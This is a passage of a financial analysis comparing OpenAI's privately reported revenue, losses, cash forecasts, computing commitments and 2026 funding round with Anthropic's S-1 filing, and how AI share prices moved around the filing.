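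Anthropic's dispute with the US government is the risk that applies least to OpenAI. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Some could go to OpenAI instead. Nolan also listed possible nationalization among the political risks, which would concern any leading AI developer.

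Anthropic's public shareholders will have little control over how it handles these risks. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), one special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Even voting together, the other shareholders could not make Anthropic sign fewer computing contracts or replace its management.

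OpenAI's investors also have limited control, since its 2025 restructuring gave a nonprofit foundation the power to appoint the board. A large investor in a private round can at least negotiate for special rights before paying. Buyers of Anthropic's listed shares can't, but they can sell on any trading day if they dislike what the company does.

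## What OpenAI told its investors about its finances

OpenAI has published no accounts, so outsiders know its finances mainly through reporters who saw documents it gave investors or heard them described. The documents show that OpenAI was growing quickly but had less revenue than Anthropic and was losing far more money. They also include two revenue figures for the same month that differ by about $20 billion.

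### September's revenue

On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. The Financial Times cited documents shared with the company's backers. Press reports in late September had put the figure at about $70 billion. AI shares fell on 8 October.

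The higher figure also came from OpenAI, which had indicated at a separate investor event that its September run rate was approaching $70 billion, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Reuters' source said the discrepancy arose mainly because OpenAI had tried to give a direct comparison with Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that investors had wanted a number calculated by Anthropic's method, and OpenAI had "grossed up" its revenue to provide one.

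The $20 billion difference therefore came from how the two figures were calculated, not from sales lost in a few weeks. But the $70 billion figure became public without an explanation of its method, and it made OpenAI look about as big as Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue was $67.8 billion annualized. At $50 billion, OpenAI was about a quarter smaller. The lower figure also made the funding round look more expensive. A $1.4 trillion valuation is 28 times $50 billion but 20 times $70 billion, which is about the multiple Anthropic's investors had paid in May.

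The Next Web reported in October that OpenAI's target for the end of 2026 was also $70 billion. That target presumably uses OpenAI's usual method, in which case revenue would have to grow 40% in three months to meet it.

Even the $50 billion figure should be treated with caution, because OpenAI later told investors that its revenue for the whole third quarter was $10 billion, or $40 billion annualized, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). If the $50 billion is September's revenue multiplied by 12, September brought in about $4.2 billion, which leaves $5.8 billion for July and August together. September's revenue would then have been more than 40% above the average for those two months. New models may explain such a jump, but OpenAI may instead have annualized revenue from only the last weeks of September.

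### Gross and net revenue

Suppose a customer pays $100 to use an AI model through a cloud provider, and the provider keeps $16. A developer that reports gross revenue records $100 of revenue and a $16 expense, while one that reports net revenue records only the $84 it receives. If the developer's other costs are $70, its profit is $14 either way, but its margin is 14% on the gross method and about 17% on the net method.

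Both methods comply with US accounting rules, but a company can't simply pick the more flattering one. It records the full price if it controls the service before the customer receives it, and only its own share if it is supplying someone else who makes the sale. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor whom Mills interviewed, said the two companies differed because of how each viewed its role, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivery.

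Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the cloud provider's cut as an expense, according to McKenna. The costs in its S-1 are consistent with this. Reuters calculated that Anthropic pays partners about 16% of the revenue it earns through them, and that such sales made up half of its revenue in 2025. At those proportions, partners would have received about $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which the $3.17 billion that Anthropic spent on sales, marketing and partnerships could include.

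Reports differ slightly on how OpenAI records sales made through partners. Mills reported that OpenAI records only its share of some of these sales, whereas KSL reported that it leaves out sales through partners such as Amazon and Google. Mills's version is more plausible because OpenAI would have to record whatever its partners pay it.

A 16% cut cannot account for the $20 billion adjustment. Even if all $70 billion of sales had gone through partners, 16% would be only $11.2 billion. Unless the adjustment included something else, partners must keep a much larger share of what customers pay for OpenAI's models. If they kept 80%, for example, $25 billion of partner sales would account for the full adjustment. Most of that $25 billion would belong to the partners, so it would be a poor reason to pay more for OpenAI's shares.

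Adjusting Anthropic's revenue downward is therefore a better way to compare the two companies. Subtracting 16% of half its sales reduces third-quarter revenue from $17.0 billion to about $15.6 billion, still more than 50% above OpenAI's $10 billion. Grossing up OpenAI's quarterly revenue in the same proportion as its September figure would give $14 billion, against Anthropic's unadjusted $17.0 billion. Anthropic is ahead on both methods, but its lead is much smaller on the second.

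### Operating losses

The Wall Street Journal saw documents showing that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. This excludes $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it, the operating loss was $13.5 billion. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026) notes that the Financial Times used this figure in December. OpenAI therefore lost $1.35 for each dollar of revenue that quarter, while Anthropic lost about 3 cents.

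The first-quarter figures below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, except for the adjusted loss and margin, which are calculated by subtracting stock pay.

| OpenAI, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | about $7.0 billion | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
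| Adjusted operating margin | about −123% | −150% | −109% |
| Operating loss including stock pay | $9.3 billion | not reported | $13.5 billion |

OpenAI's margin improved sharply in the third quarter from an unusually bad second quarter, but only modestly from the start of the year. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $3.3 billion and costs other than stock compensation rose by $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. Some of that spending may be on models that will bring in revenue later.

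OpenAI's losses overstate how fast it uses up cash. In the first quarter it had an operating loss of $9.3 billion but burned $3.7 billion in cash. Stock-based compensation accounts for $2.3 billion of the difference, and the rest must be other noncash costs or the timing of payments. The net loss was larger, at $21.3 billion, mainly because of a $12.4 billion charge for revaluing investors' rights. Anthropic recorded similar charges on its convertible notes.

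OpenAI's losses are best documented for earlier years. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* drew on leaked audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. The operating loss grew from $8.78 billion in 2024 to $20.92 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot, while sales and marketing costs rose fivefold to $5.73 billion. In the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI lost at least $32.9 billion, not counting stock pay in the second quarter.

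### The $278 billion cash forecast

OpenAI forecast negative free cash flow totaling $278 billion for 2026 to 2030 in a presentation that the Financial Times saw in September, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. Free cash flow is the cash a business has left after paying for its operations and capital spending. OpenAI expected revenue to grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77% a year. Revenue over the five years would total $840 billion, slightly less than the $856 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on computing and infrastructure alone.

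The forecast had worsened greatly since early 2025. The first three totals below are sums of yearly forecasts published by The Decoder. The May figure comes from *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026).

| When OpenAI made the forecast | Total cash flow, 2026 to 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| First quarter of 2025 | +$14 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | −$69 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | −$179 billion |
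| May 2026 | −$305 billion |
| September 2026 | −$278 billion |

The measures may differ slightly, but not by enough to explain a change this large. An investor could read the trend as a sign that OpenAI had lost control of its costs or that it had decided to build a much bigger company. OpenAI could spend less than planned if it failed to raise the money, at least where it had not yet signed contracts.

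OpenAI's forecast of $36 billion in revenue for 2026 looks reasonable. The company had brought in $22.4 billion by the end of September, leaving $13.6 billion to go. At September's pace it would bring in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, so fairly modest growth would be enough. Meeting this year's forecast would be weak evidence that OpenAI can bring in $350 billion in 2030.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was on track to use up the money from its March round by 2028. A new round of $30 billion would cover only 11% of the five-year shortfall, and one of $20 billion would cover 7%. Anyone who invested in the autumn was therefore also betting that other investors, lenders or public shareholders would provide much larger sums later, so even investors who liked the business had reason to worry about how others viewed the company.

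### Computing commitments

Reports of OpenAI's computing commitments range from about $600 billion to $1.4 trillion, partly because they mix signed contracts with spending plans.

| Amount | Date | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.4 trillion | before February 2026 | Altman's public statements about infrastructure commitments |
| about $600 billion | February 2026 | planned spending on computing by 2030 |
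| about $665 billion | first quarter of 2026 | purchase commitments reported from financial statements |
| over $1.15 trillion | 28 April 2026 | analysts' estimate from announced deals |
| $856 billion | September 2026 | forecast spending on computing and infrastructure by 2030 |

The $1.4 trillion is the largest figure but not a good measure of what OpenAI is legally bound to pay. Think Intelligence's *OpenAI's Staggering Financial Blueprint* describes the $600 billion figure that OpenAI later gave investors as a significant recalibration of the $1.4 trillion. Capacity instead treats the $600 billion as additional to contracts already signed. This seems unlikely unless many of the contracts run well past 2030, because adding $600 billion to $665 billion of existing commitments would give nearly $1.3 trillion, far above the $856 billion in the September forecast.

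The $665 billion is probably the best available figure for signed contracts. It comes from The Information's review of company financial statements, according to Augment's *OpenAI*, and covers long-term access to resources such as chips, power and data centers. OpenAI reportedly had no debt and less than $750 million of lease obligations at the time, while Anthropic had committed hundreds of billions to leases by June.

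PitchBook (2026) reached its higher estimate by adding up deals with seven suppliers, including $350 billion with Broadcom, $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The deals it lists sum to about $1.25 trillion, $100 billion more than its stated total. The difference matches an addition to OpenAI's contract with Amazon in early 2026, which PitchBook may have left out of the total. Some of the chip deals may also not yet be binding, which would explain much of the gap between this estimate and the $665 billion.

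The yearly bills matter more to an investor than the total. PitchBook reported that the Oracle contract requires OpenAI to pay $60 billion a year from 2027, more than the $53 billion of net revenue PitchBook expected it to earn that year. That April estimate now looks low, because OpenAI's run rate had nearly reached $53 billion by September. Even so, Oracle could take most of OpenAI's revenue in 2027.

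### The two companies compared

In this table, "filed" means the figure comes from Anthropic's S-1 or its amendments. "Reported" means journalists got it from OpenAI's documents or from people familiar with them, and "estimated" means it is a calculation or an analyst's count.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third-quarter revenue, company's own method | $10.0 billion (reported) | $17.0 billion (filed) |
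| Third-quarter revenue, without partners' share | $10.0 billion (reported) | about $15.6 billion (estimated) |
| Growth on the second quarter | nearly 50% (reported) | 47% (filed) |
| Third-quarter operating loss | $13.5 billion (reported) | $0.57 billion (filed) |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | −109% (reported) | 15% (filed) |
| Annualized revenue | nearly $50 billion, September (reported) | $67.8 billion, third quarter (estimated) |
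| Cash and short-term investments | over $73 billion, first quarter (reported) | $131.7 billion, end of June (filed) |
| Free cash flow | −$3.7 billion, first quarter (reported) | about $3.45 billion, first half (estimated) |
| Forecast free cash flow, 2026 to 2030 | −$278 billion (reported) | no comparable filed figure |
| Computing and infrastructure commitments | about $665 billion, first quarter (reported); over $1.15 trillion, April (estimated) | $895.4 billion, 2 November, including some other spending (filed) |

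The operating losses are the most useful figures to compare. The choice between gross and net revenue does not affect them, and a gap of about $13 billion in one quarter is too large for ordinary accounting differences to explain. The adjusted margins are less comparable because Anthropic also excludes noncash donations. The commitments are the least comparable because Anthropic's total is seven months newer and includes leases that run for decades.

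### OpenAI's case

OpenAI's quarterly revenue growth rose from 18% in the second quarter to nearly 50% in the third, while Anthropic's slowed from 144% to a similar rate. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times its level a year earlier. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the growth to demand for newer models and enterprise products. Bloomberg also cited aggressive price cuts and a push into AI agents. Price cuts can win customers quickly but make it harder to profit from those customers.

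In early November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that enterprise sales had doubled in the third quarter and now made up more than half of revenue. If that share applies to the whole quarter, enterprise revenue rose from roughly $2.5 billion to $5 billion, while other revenue rose about 19%, from $4.2 billion to $5 billion. Nearly all the acceleration would then have come from businesses. Brockman's statement is hard to check because the reports do not define an enterprise sale. The term might cover both companies that buy ChatGPT subscriptions for their staff and companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models, and a downturn could affect their spending very differently.

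The change supports OpenAI's claim that it can compete for the customers who made Anthropic successful. It also makes Anthropic's accounts a more relevant benchmark than they would be for a company that earned most of its revenue from consumer subscriptions.

OpenAI still has a much larger consumer audience to build on. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users on 2 November, up from 1 billion two months earlier, according to Sacra. OpenAI has yet to realize most of this audience's potential value. Its advertising business had reached only $1 billion of annualized revenue in August (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), about 2% of the September total.

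OpenAI also pitched investors on its computing capacity. In April, it sent them a memo estimating that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 against Anthropic's 1.4, and describing Anthropic as short of computing, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic's expensive short-term purchases in the third quarter lend some support to that description. But Anthropic earned more revenue, and did so with less capacity if OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity is right and the gap persisted into 2026.

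Brockman also said that OpenAI would be ready to list in 2027. A listing would give it access to far more money before the March funds ran out. OpenAI said it was not listing in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. Some investors gave the Financial Times another reason, saying that people inside the company worried about how the market would value a business that was still losing money.

### How reliable the private figures are

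The quarterly results are probably close to correct. Several news organizations reported the same revenue, and the adjusted loss and stock pay add up to the operating loss reported weeks later. But all the reports could be based on the same OpenAI documents, so their agreement does not confirm that the accounts are right. Outsiders also have not seen the notes that would explain, for example, how much revenue came through Microsoft.

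The accounts of large listed companies that deal with OpenAI provide a partial check on its figures. According to Parekh's *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*, Amazon disclosed that OpenAI had added $100 billion to its cloud commitment in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft's accounts once allowed a rough estimate of OpenAI's losses. Microsoft recorded a $4.1 billion loss on its investment in the third quarter of 2025, when it was thought to own about 32.5% of OpenAI. From this, a Bernstein analyst inferred that OpenAI had lost more than $12 billion, according to Osipov's *Record loss*. Such disclosures can confirm a contract or a loss, but they cannot show which of OpenAI's products make money.

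In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported from investor documents that OpenAI expected $13 billion of sales, $22 billion of spending and a net loss of $9 billion that year. The audited accounts later showed about the expected revenue but an operating loss of nearly $21 billion. The $9 billion was probably a forecast of cash burn, since The Decoder lists the same amount as OpenAI's cash forecast and puts the actual burn at about $8 billion. OpenAI had predicted its cash use quite well, but anyone who took the figure for an accounting loss would have expected less than half the actual operating loss.

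Funds considering the autumn round may have seen much more than the press did, so gaps in public knowledge do not prove that investors were poorly informed. OpenAI could still choose what to show each investor, and in September it had given different investors different revenue figures. Even an investor who accepted the explanation for the difference might have asked for more checks on the other numbers.

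OpenAI shared its third-quarter results on 10 November, too late to have influenced the lower funding target reported on 30 October. But the $278 billion forecast and the confusion over revenue were public before Anthropic published its S-1. By then, investors had also demanded a direct comparison with Anthropic, and OpenAI had calculated the $70 billion figure to provide one.

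## How OpenAI's round changed from September to December

On 15 September, the Financial Times reported that large investors had opened talks about buying OpenAI shares at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. According to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI believed it should get at least $1.5 trillion, citing demand for its coding tool, Codex, and its latest models. By December, the round's valuation was close to the investors' first offer, and OpenAI was still short of its fundraising target, which it had already cut by a third.

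| Reported | Amount sought | Valuation | State of the round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15–16 September | no figure | $1.2 trillion offered, $1.5 trillion wanted | early talks |
| 29 September | at least $30 billion | about $1.4 trillion | early talks |
| 22 October | up to $30 billion | $1.25 trillion | signatures due by 30 October |
| 30 October | about $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | less than half of $30 billion raised |
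| 6 November | up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | $11 billion paid |
| 12 November | no new figure | $1.25 trillion | $15 billion raised, in one account |
| 1 December | $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | still open, with more time to close |

### From the first offer to the extension

OpenAI planned to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times (2026) carried under the headline *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value*. People familiar with the talks described the round as a bridge that would fund OpenAI in place of an IPO. One said investors were driving the demand. The people also warned that the talks were at an early stage and could change.

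Some investors then objected to the valuation, and on 22 October the press reported that OpenAI had cut it to $1.25 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). CNBC reported that day that OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion at the new valuation and wanted signatures by the end of the following week. OpenAI had not yet settled the round's final size.

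OpenAI cut its target to about $20 billion on 30 October, the day of the deadline. It had secured about $11 billion by then, according to reports collected in *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*. Bloomberg's sources, cited in Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026), said investors wired that sum to OpenAI on 6 November. OpenAI could raise up to $9 billion more over the following weeks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026) reported on 8 November that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the round remained open.

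It is unclear how much money came in after that. On 12 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reposted a social media message that cited CNBC for a total of $15 billion. But on 2 December, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round* (Pritchard, 2026) still put the total at about $11 billion. The higher figure may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid, or Pritchard may have repeated a number from early November. OpenAI was therefore $5 billion to $9 billion short when, according to Pritchard's account of a Financial Times report, it extended the round. Kitson wrote the same day that OpenAI might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless markets improved significantly.

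In a television interview, Friar said the higher valuation had started with a media report and never came from OpenAI (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). However, two investors said OpenAI first asked for $1.5 trillion, and the Financial Times, citing documents, reported that investors had resisted $1.4 trillion. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI discussed the higher price without making a formal offer. If Friar is right, OpenAI never cut its valuation, and the evidence of weak demand begins with the smaller target on 30 October.

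### Whether $1.25 trillion includes the new money

The $1.25 trillion is a pre-money valuation, as CNBC reported on 22 October and Friar confirmed in November. The HedgeCo.Net article says the Financial Times gave the figure as post-money, but Friar is the better authority because she is OpenAI's finance chief. The post-money valuation was therefore about $1.26 trillion after the first $11 billion, and would be $1.27 trillion if OpenAI raised all $20 billion.

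Whether the new valuation is pre-money or post-money makes little difference, because the $20 billion raise is less than 2% of the total. The distinction matters much more in a comparison with March, when OpenAI raised $122 billion. The valuation has risen 71% from the March pre-money valuation of $730 billion, but only 47% from the post-money valuation of $852 billion.

The 47% figure better measures how much a March investor had gained. If OpenAI had 852 million shares worth $1,000 each after the March round and issued no more before the autumn, a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion would make each share worth about $1,467. The 71% figure wrongly counts the money investors paid in during March as a gain in the value of their shares.

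Friar described the new price as almost 50% above March's. OpenAI stated in March that the $852 billion valuation was post-money, which settles the doubt about its basis that led Ehsan to call the comparison approximate. The number of shares is still uncertain. New stock for employees would make the gain per share smaller than the 47% rise from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion, while the gain would be larger if the $1.25 trillion leaves out shares that OpenAI had promised in March but not yet issued.

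Cutting the valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion lowered the share price by about 11%, so investors could buy 12% more shares for the same money.

### The investors and their terms

Investors from the United Arab Emirates, including the Abu Dhabi state-backed fund MGX, were likely to be the largest backers, Dina reported from the Financial Times. The deal would also give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. This would add to OpenAI's spending commitments only if it used the option. The amount of computing and the rent are not public.

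This option makes the share price harder to interpret. If the UAE investors, or companies connected to them, own the data centers, they might accept a higher price for OpenAI's shares in the hope of gaining a large tenant. The $1.25 trillion valuation could therefore be higher than an investor who gets only the shares, such as a pension fund, would have accepted. Amazon and Nvidia had a similar mix of motives in March, because they sell OpenAI computing and chips.

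CNBC reported that the investment firm Coatue was leading the round with the UAE investors, but Bloomberg said Coatue was still in talks to do so. The venture capital firms Founders Fund, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz also planned to invest. OpenAI had talked to the asset manager BlackRock, but the Financial Times did not name it among the planned investors on 30 October. Ehsan reported that SoftBank and MGX took part in the first close.

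Most of these investors already owned shares in OpenAI. MGX and Andreessen Horowitz had agreed to co-lead about $10 billion of the March round, and Coatue was set to join them, according to The Star's *OpenAI set to raise US$10bil from investors* (2026). SoftBank and Sequoia also invested in March. Existing shareholders have a reason to support a high price, because it lets them report a higher value for the shares they already hold. They also know the company better than most newcomers. Their participation shows that these funds had not lost confidence in OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence that new investors found the price attractive.

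Sequoia's part in the first close is uncertain. As of 30 October it planned to invest, but on 2 December Kitson listed it among companies OpenAI still expected to contribute. SoftBank was on the same list, even though it had reportedly joined the first close. SoftBank may have planned a second payment, or the reports may conflict.

OpenAI also planned to sell shares later, at the same price institutions paid, to wealthy individuals and to family offices, which manage the money of rich families. If these investors put in $3 billion, roughly what individuals had invested through banks in March, they would cover a third of the $9 billion left to raise after the first close. By December, however, some advisers were reporting very little interest from these clients.

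### What a smaller target can show

A target is the nonbinding amount a company hopes to raise. A company may set a high target to signal confidence, or a low one so that it can later announce that investors wanted more. A commitment is an investor's promise to invest a certain sum. It usually becomes binding when the investor signs a purchase agreement, although the agreement may contain conditions. An allocation is the amount of stock the company lets an investor buy, which in a popular round can be much less than the investor requested. The sale closes when the investor pays and receives the shares.

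The press does not always distinguish these stages, and companies can also use the words loosely. OpenAI described $122 billion as committed in March, but Amazon would provide $35 billion of that only if OpenAI went public or reached a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). That $35 billion was more than the whole amount OpenAI sought in September. When OpenAI postponed its IPO to 2027, it also delayed one of the two ways of obtaining that money.

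Comparing the $11 billion raised in November with March's $122 billion exaggerates the fall in demand, because the $11 billion was cash. The investors also differed. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised $110 billion of the March total. Capital Brief's *OpenAI raises record USD122b with USD3b from individual investors via banks* reported that the other $12 billion came from additional institutions and individuals. The first close in November raised almost as much as those smaller investors provided in March, and at a much higher share price. But SoftBank's contribution to the $11 billion is unknown, so other investors may have provided considerably less.

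The autumn round shrank as its deadline approached, whereas the March round had grown from the $110 billion announced in February to $122 billion. The autumn round's first close brought in 37% of the original target and 55% of the reduced one.

These percentages do not show how many investors refused. Suppose ten funds each planned to invest $3 billion. The total would fall from $30 billion to $20 billion if all ten cut their investments to $2 billion, or if three dropped out and a fourth invested only $2 billion. The Financial Times reported that some investors had cut their commitments. OpenAI may also never have found investors for the full $30 billion.

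The smaller target is even weaker evidence about investors' reasons. A fund might have thought the price too high, been saving money for Anthropic's IPO, or had less room for private companies after its listed shares fell. If a fund can hold at most 10% of its assets in private companies, its limit drops from $10 billion to $9 billion when falling markets reduce its assets from $100 billion to $90 billion. If it already holds $9 billion in private companies, it can't buy more, even if it wants to invest in OpenAI.

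OpenAI could also manage with a smaller round. CNBC reported that OpenAI had pitched the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO, and its money from March was expected to last until 2028. OpenAI may have preferred $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation to a larger sum at a lower valuation, which would have diluted existing shareholders more. If it had urgently needed cash, it would probably have cut the valuation again.

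The amount investors had paid by a given date, and the price, are better evidence. They show that OpenAI could sell about $11 billion of shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation by early November, but could not sell all $20 billion by the end of the month. Reports on demand at other prices are much less precise. The investors who offered to buy at a $1.2 trillion valuation in September may have wanted $5 billion of shares or $50 billion.

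### What the order of events shows

The press reported OpenAI's lower valuation four days before Anthropic's S-1 came out, so the accounts published in the S-1 cannot explain it. But some investors had other ways to see Anthropic's figures before then.

Existing Anthropic investors, such as Sequoia, had probably seen the company's private accounts. Before a company publishes an S-1, US rules also allow it to ask large institutions confidentially whether they would buy its shares. Anthropic gave investors its third-quarter revenue in mid-October, about a week before the news of OpenAI's lower valuation. It is not public which of OpenAI's prospective investors received those figures.

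Everyone else could read about the leaked draft starting on 29 September, the day Bloomberg reported OpenAI's plan to seek $1.4 trillion. They then had more than three weeks to compare the companies before OpenAI's valuation fell. Two other developments in that period may have caused the drop. AI shares had been declining since early October, and the lower figure for OpenAI's revenue had come out on 8 October.

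But ordinary bargaining may be enough to explain the lower valuation. Investors had offered about $1.2 trillion in mid-September, before the leak, and OpenAI settled for only $50 billion more. The price they were willing to pay seems to have changed little in five weeks, while OpenAI gave up most of the extra amount it had asked for. Investors' opinion of OpenAI could still have worsened, since a company growing so fast might have expected better offers by late October.

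The reduction in size is more likely to have been an effect of the S-1. On 22 October, people familiar with the deal thought OpenAI was close to raising up to $30 billion. Eight days later, the valuation was the same, but the target was $10 billion lower. Anthropic's accounts came out between those dates, and investors had until Friday of that week to decide whether to sign. Investors who had been waiting for the accounts could have used them to reconsider OpenAI's price.

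AI shares also fell sharply that week, so the dates don't show how much each of the two causes contributed. The change may also have been less sudden than the dates suggest, because newspapers report decisions some time after companies and investors make them. People close to a deal often have a reason to make it sound popular while investors are still deciding, so "up to $30 billion" may have been optimistic from the start.

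At the first close, four days after Anthropic added its third-quarter loss and total spending commitments to the S-1, OpenAI received about as much as investors had reportedly promised before the disclosure. The new figures apparently did not cause large withdrawals by these investors, although those who had signed binding agreements may have been unable to withdraw.

The missing $5 billion to $9 billion is harder to attribute to one bad week in the market. OpenAI had from early November to the start of December to raise it, during which it gave investors its third-quarter results. It had hoped to finish the round before Anthropic listed. Instead, as Pritchard points out, it had to persuade the remaining investors to accept a fixed price that they could compare with the market value of Anthropic's shares.

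## What share prices show

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, closed at a record on 6 October. By the close on 30 October, the deadline for OpenAI's investors to commit, it had fallen 7.8%. OpenAI has no listed shares, so market prices show only indirectly how investors' view of it changed, though they do show how hard it was to raise money for AI that month. From 19 November, investors could also see a daily share price for OpenAI's closest competitor.

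### The October sell-off

News about OpenAI contributed to one of the first sharp falls. The Nasdaq lost 1.25% on 8 October, its worst day since mid-August, after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $50 billion. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) lists bigger losses among AI suppliers. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 8%, and Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, fell 5.5%. Shares had opened lower before the report appeared, so it explains only part of the fall.

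Doubts about OpenAI's revenue helped push AI shares down, and lower share prices may then have left some funds with less to invest in OpenAI.

Later in the month, reporters mostly blamed the cost of borrowing. Choe (2026) wrote in *Wall Street rises as AI stocks keep swinging* that investors feared loans for data centers and chips had become so expensive that they threatened the AI boom. Even the US government was paying about 5% to borrow for ten years. CoreWeave, which borrows to buy its chips, was down 5.5% early on 26 October, later up 6.6%, and finished the day up 1.8%.

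Expensive borrowing most hurts companies that will need outside money for years. OpenAI expected to use up $278 billion of cash by 2030, so market-wide worry about borrowing costs was also a reason to worry about OpenAI.

Until the last days of October, the losses were mostly limited to AI shares. On 27 October the S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, was within 1.2% of its record, according to Associated Press' *Broadcom and other AI stocks lift Wall Street closer to another record* (2026). 정 (2026) reported in *앤트로픽 IPO 기대에 뉴욕증시 이틀째 상승⋯나스닥 1.18%↑* that the main index of chip shares was still more than 20% below its June record.

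Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12% on Thursday 29 October after publishing its quarterly results, and the Nasdaq fell 2.9% on Friday. The Next Web's story on Alphabet was about AI search and advertising, which have little to do with the finances of a company that sells AI models. Dina gave no specific cause for Friday's fall beyond the week's selling of AI shares. The Nasdaq must already have been about 5% below its record on Thursday evening. News of OpenAI's lower target came out on Friday, so much of that day's fall probably happened too late to influence the decision to lower it.

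### How shares moved after the filing

AI shares rose on 26 October, when Anthropic published its S-1, and again the next day. The table compares those gains with the losses of 8 October.

| | 8 October | 26 October | 27 October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.25% | +0.8% | +1.2% |
| Nvidia | −2.9% | +2.4% | +0.9% |
| Broadcom | −4% | +2.3% | +4% |
| AMD | −4% | +2.8% | +5% |
| CoreWeave | −8% | +1.8% | +7.9% |

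Several outlets credited the filing for Monday's gains. Kiplinger's *Stocks Start a Big Week With Solid Gains* linked the rebound to the filing, and ABC Bourse's *USA* (2026) reported that chip shares had lifted the technology sector after the prospectus came out. In *앤트로픽 상장 신청에 뉴욕증시 상승⋯나스닥 0.83%↑*, 정 (2026) suggested that Anthropic's cash of about $113 billion, not counting short-term investments, had reassured investors worried about the cost of AI. But Choe described the same day's trading without crediting the filing. Nvidia had just fallen for three straight weeks, so some of its gain may have been an ordinary rebound.

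The link is clearer for Broadcom on Tuesday. Broadcom had announced $63 billion of financing to supply Anthropic with chips and networking equipment. The stockbroker D.A. Davidson also upgraded Broadcom's shares, citing Anthropic's IPO, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks extend gains driven by tech rally* (2026). Anthropic's filing listed $161.2 billion in equipment lease commitments to Broadcom. Investors therefore had reason to think that Broadcom would sell more chips and that Anthropic could pay for them.

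Shares in companies with stakes in the two labs moved much less. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google almost 14%, but on Monday Amazon's shares rose only 0.4% and Alphabet's fell 1.1%. Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, gained 1.5%, about twice as much as the S&P 500. Its gain suggests that the S-1 did not immediately make stock-market investors much more pessimistic about OpenAI, since that could have led them to sell Microsoft shares.

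This is weak evidence, though, because even a large stake in OpenAI is a small part of a company like Microsoft. Suppose a listed company worth $3 trillion owns a fifth of OpenAI. If investors valued OpenAI at 10% less than $1.25 trillion, the stake would lose $25 billion, and the company's shares should fall by about 0.8%. Ordinary news can easily hide a change of that size. Microsoft's shares could also have moved because it sells computing to Anthropic and was two days from publishing its results.

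Investors had also known the outline of Anthropic's finances since the September leak, so the modest gains could reflect relief that the company was going ahead with its IPO in a poor market more than anything new in its accounts. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, expected a successful Anthropic IPO to help OpenAI list the following year.

### Anthropic's IPO price and trading

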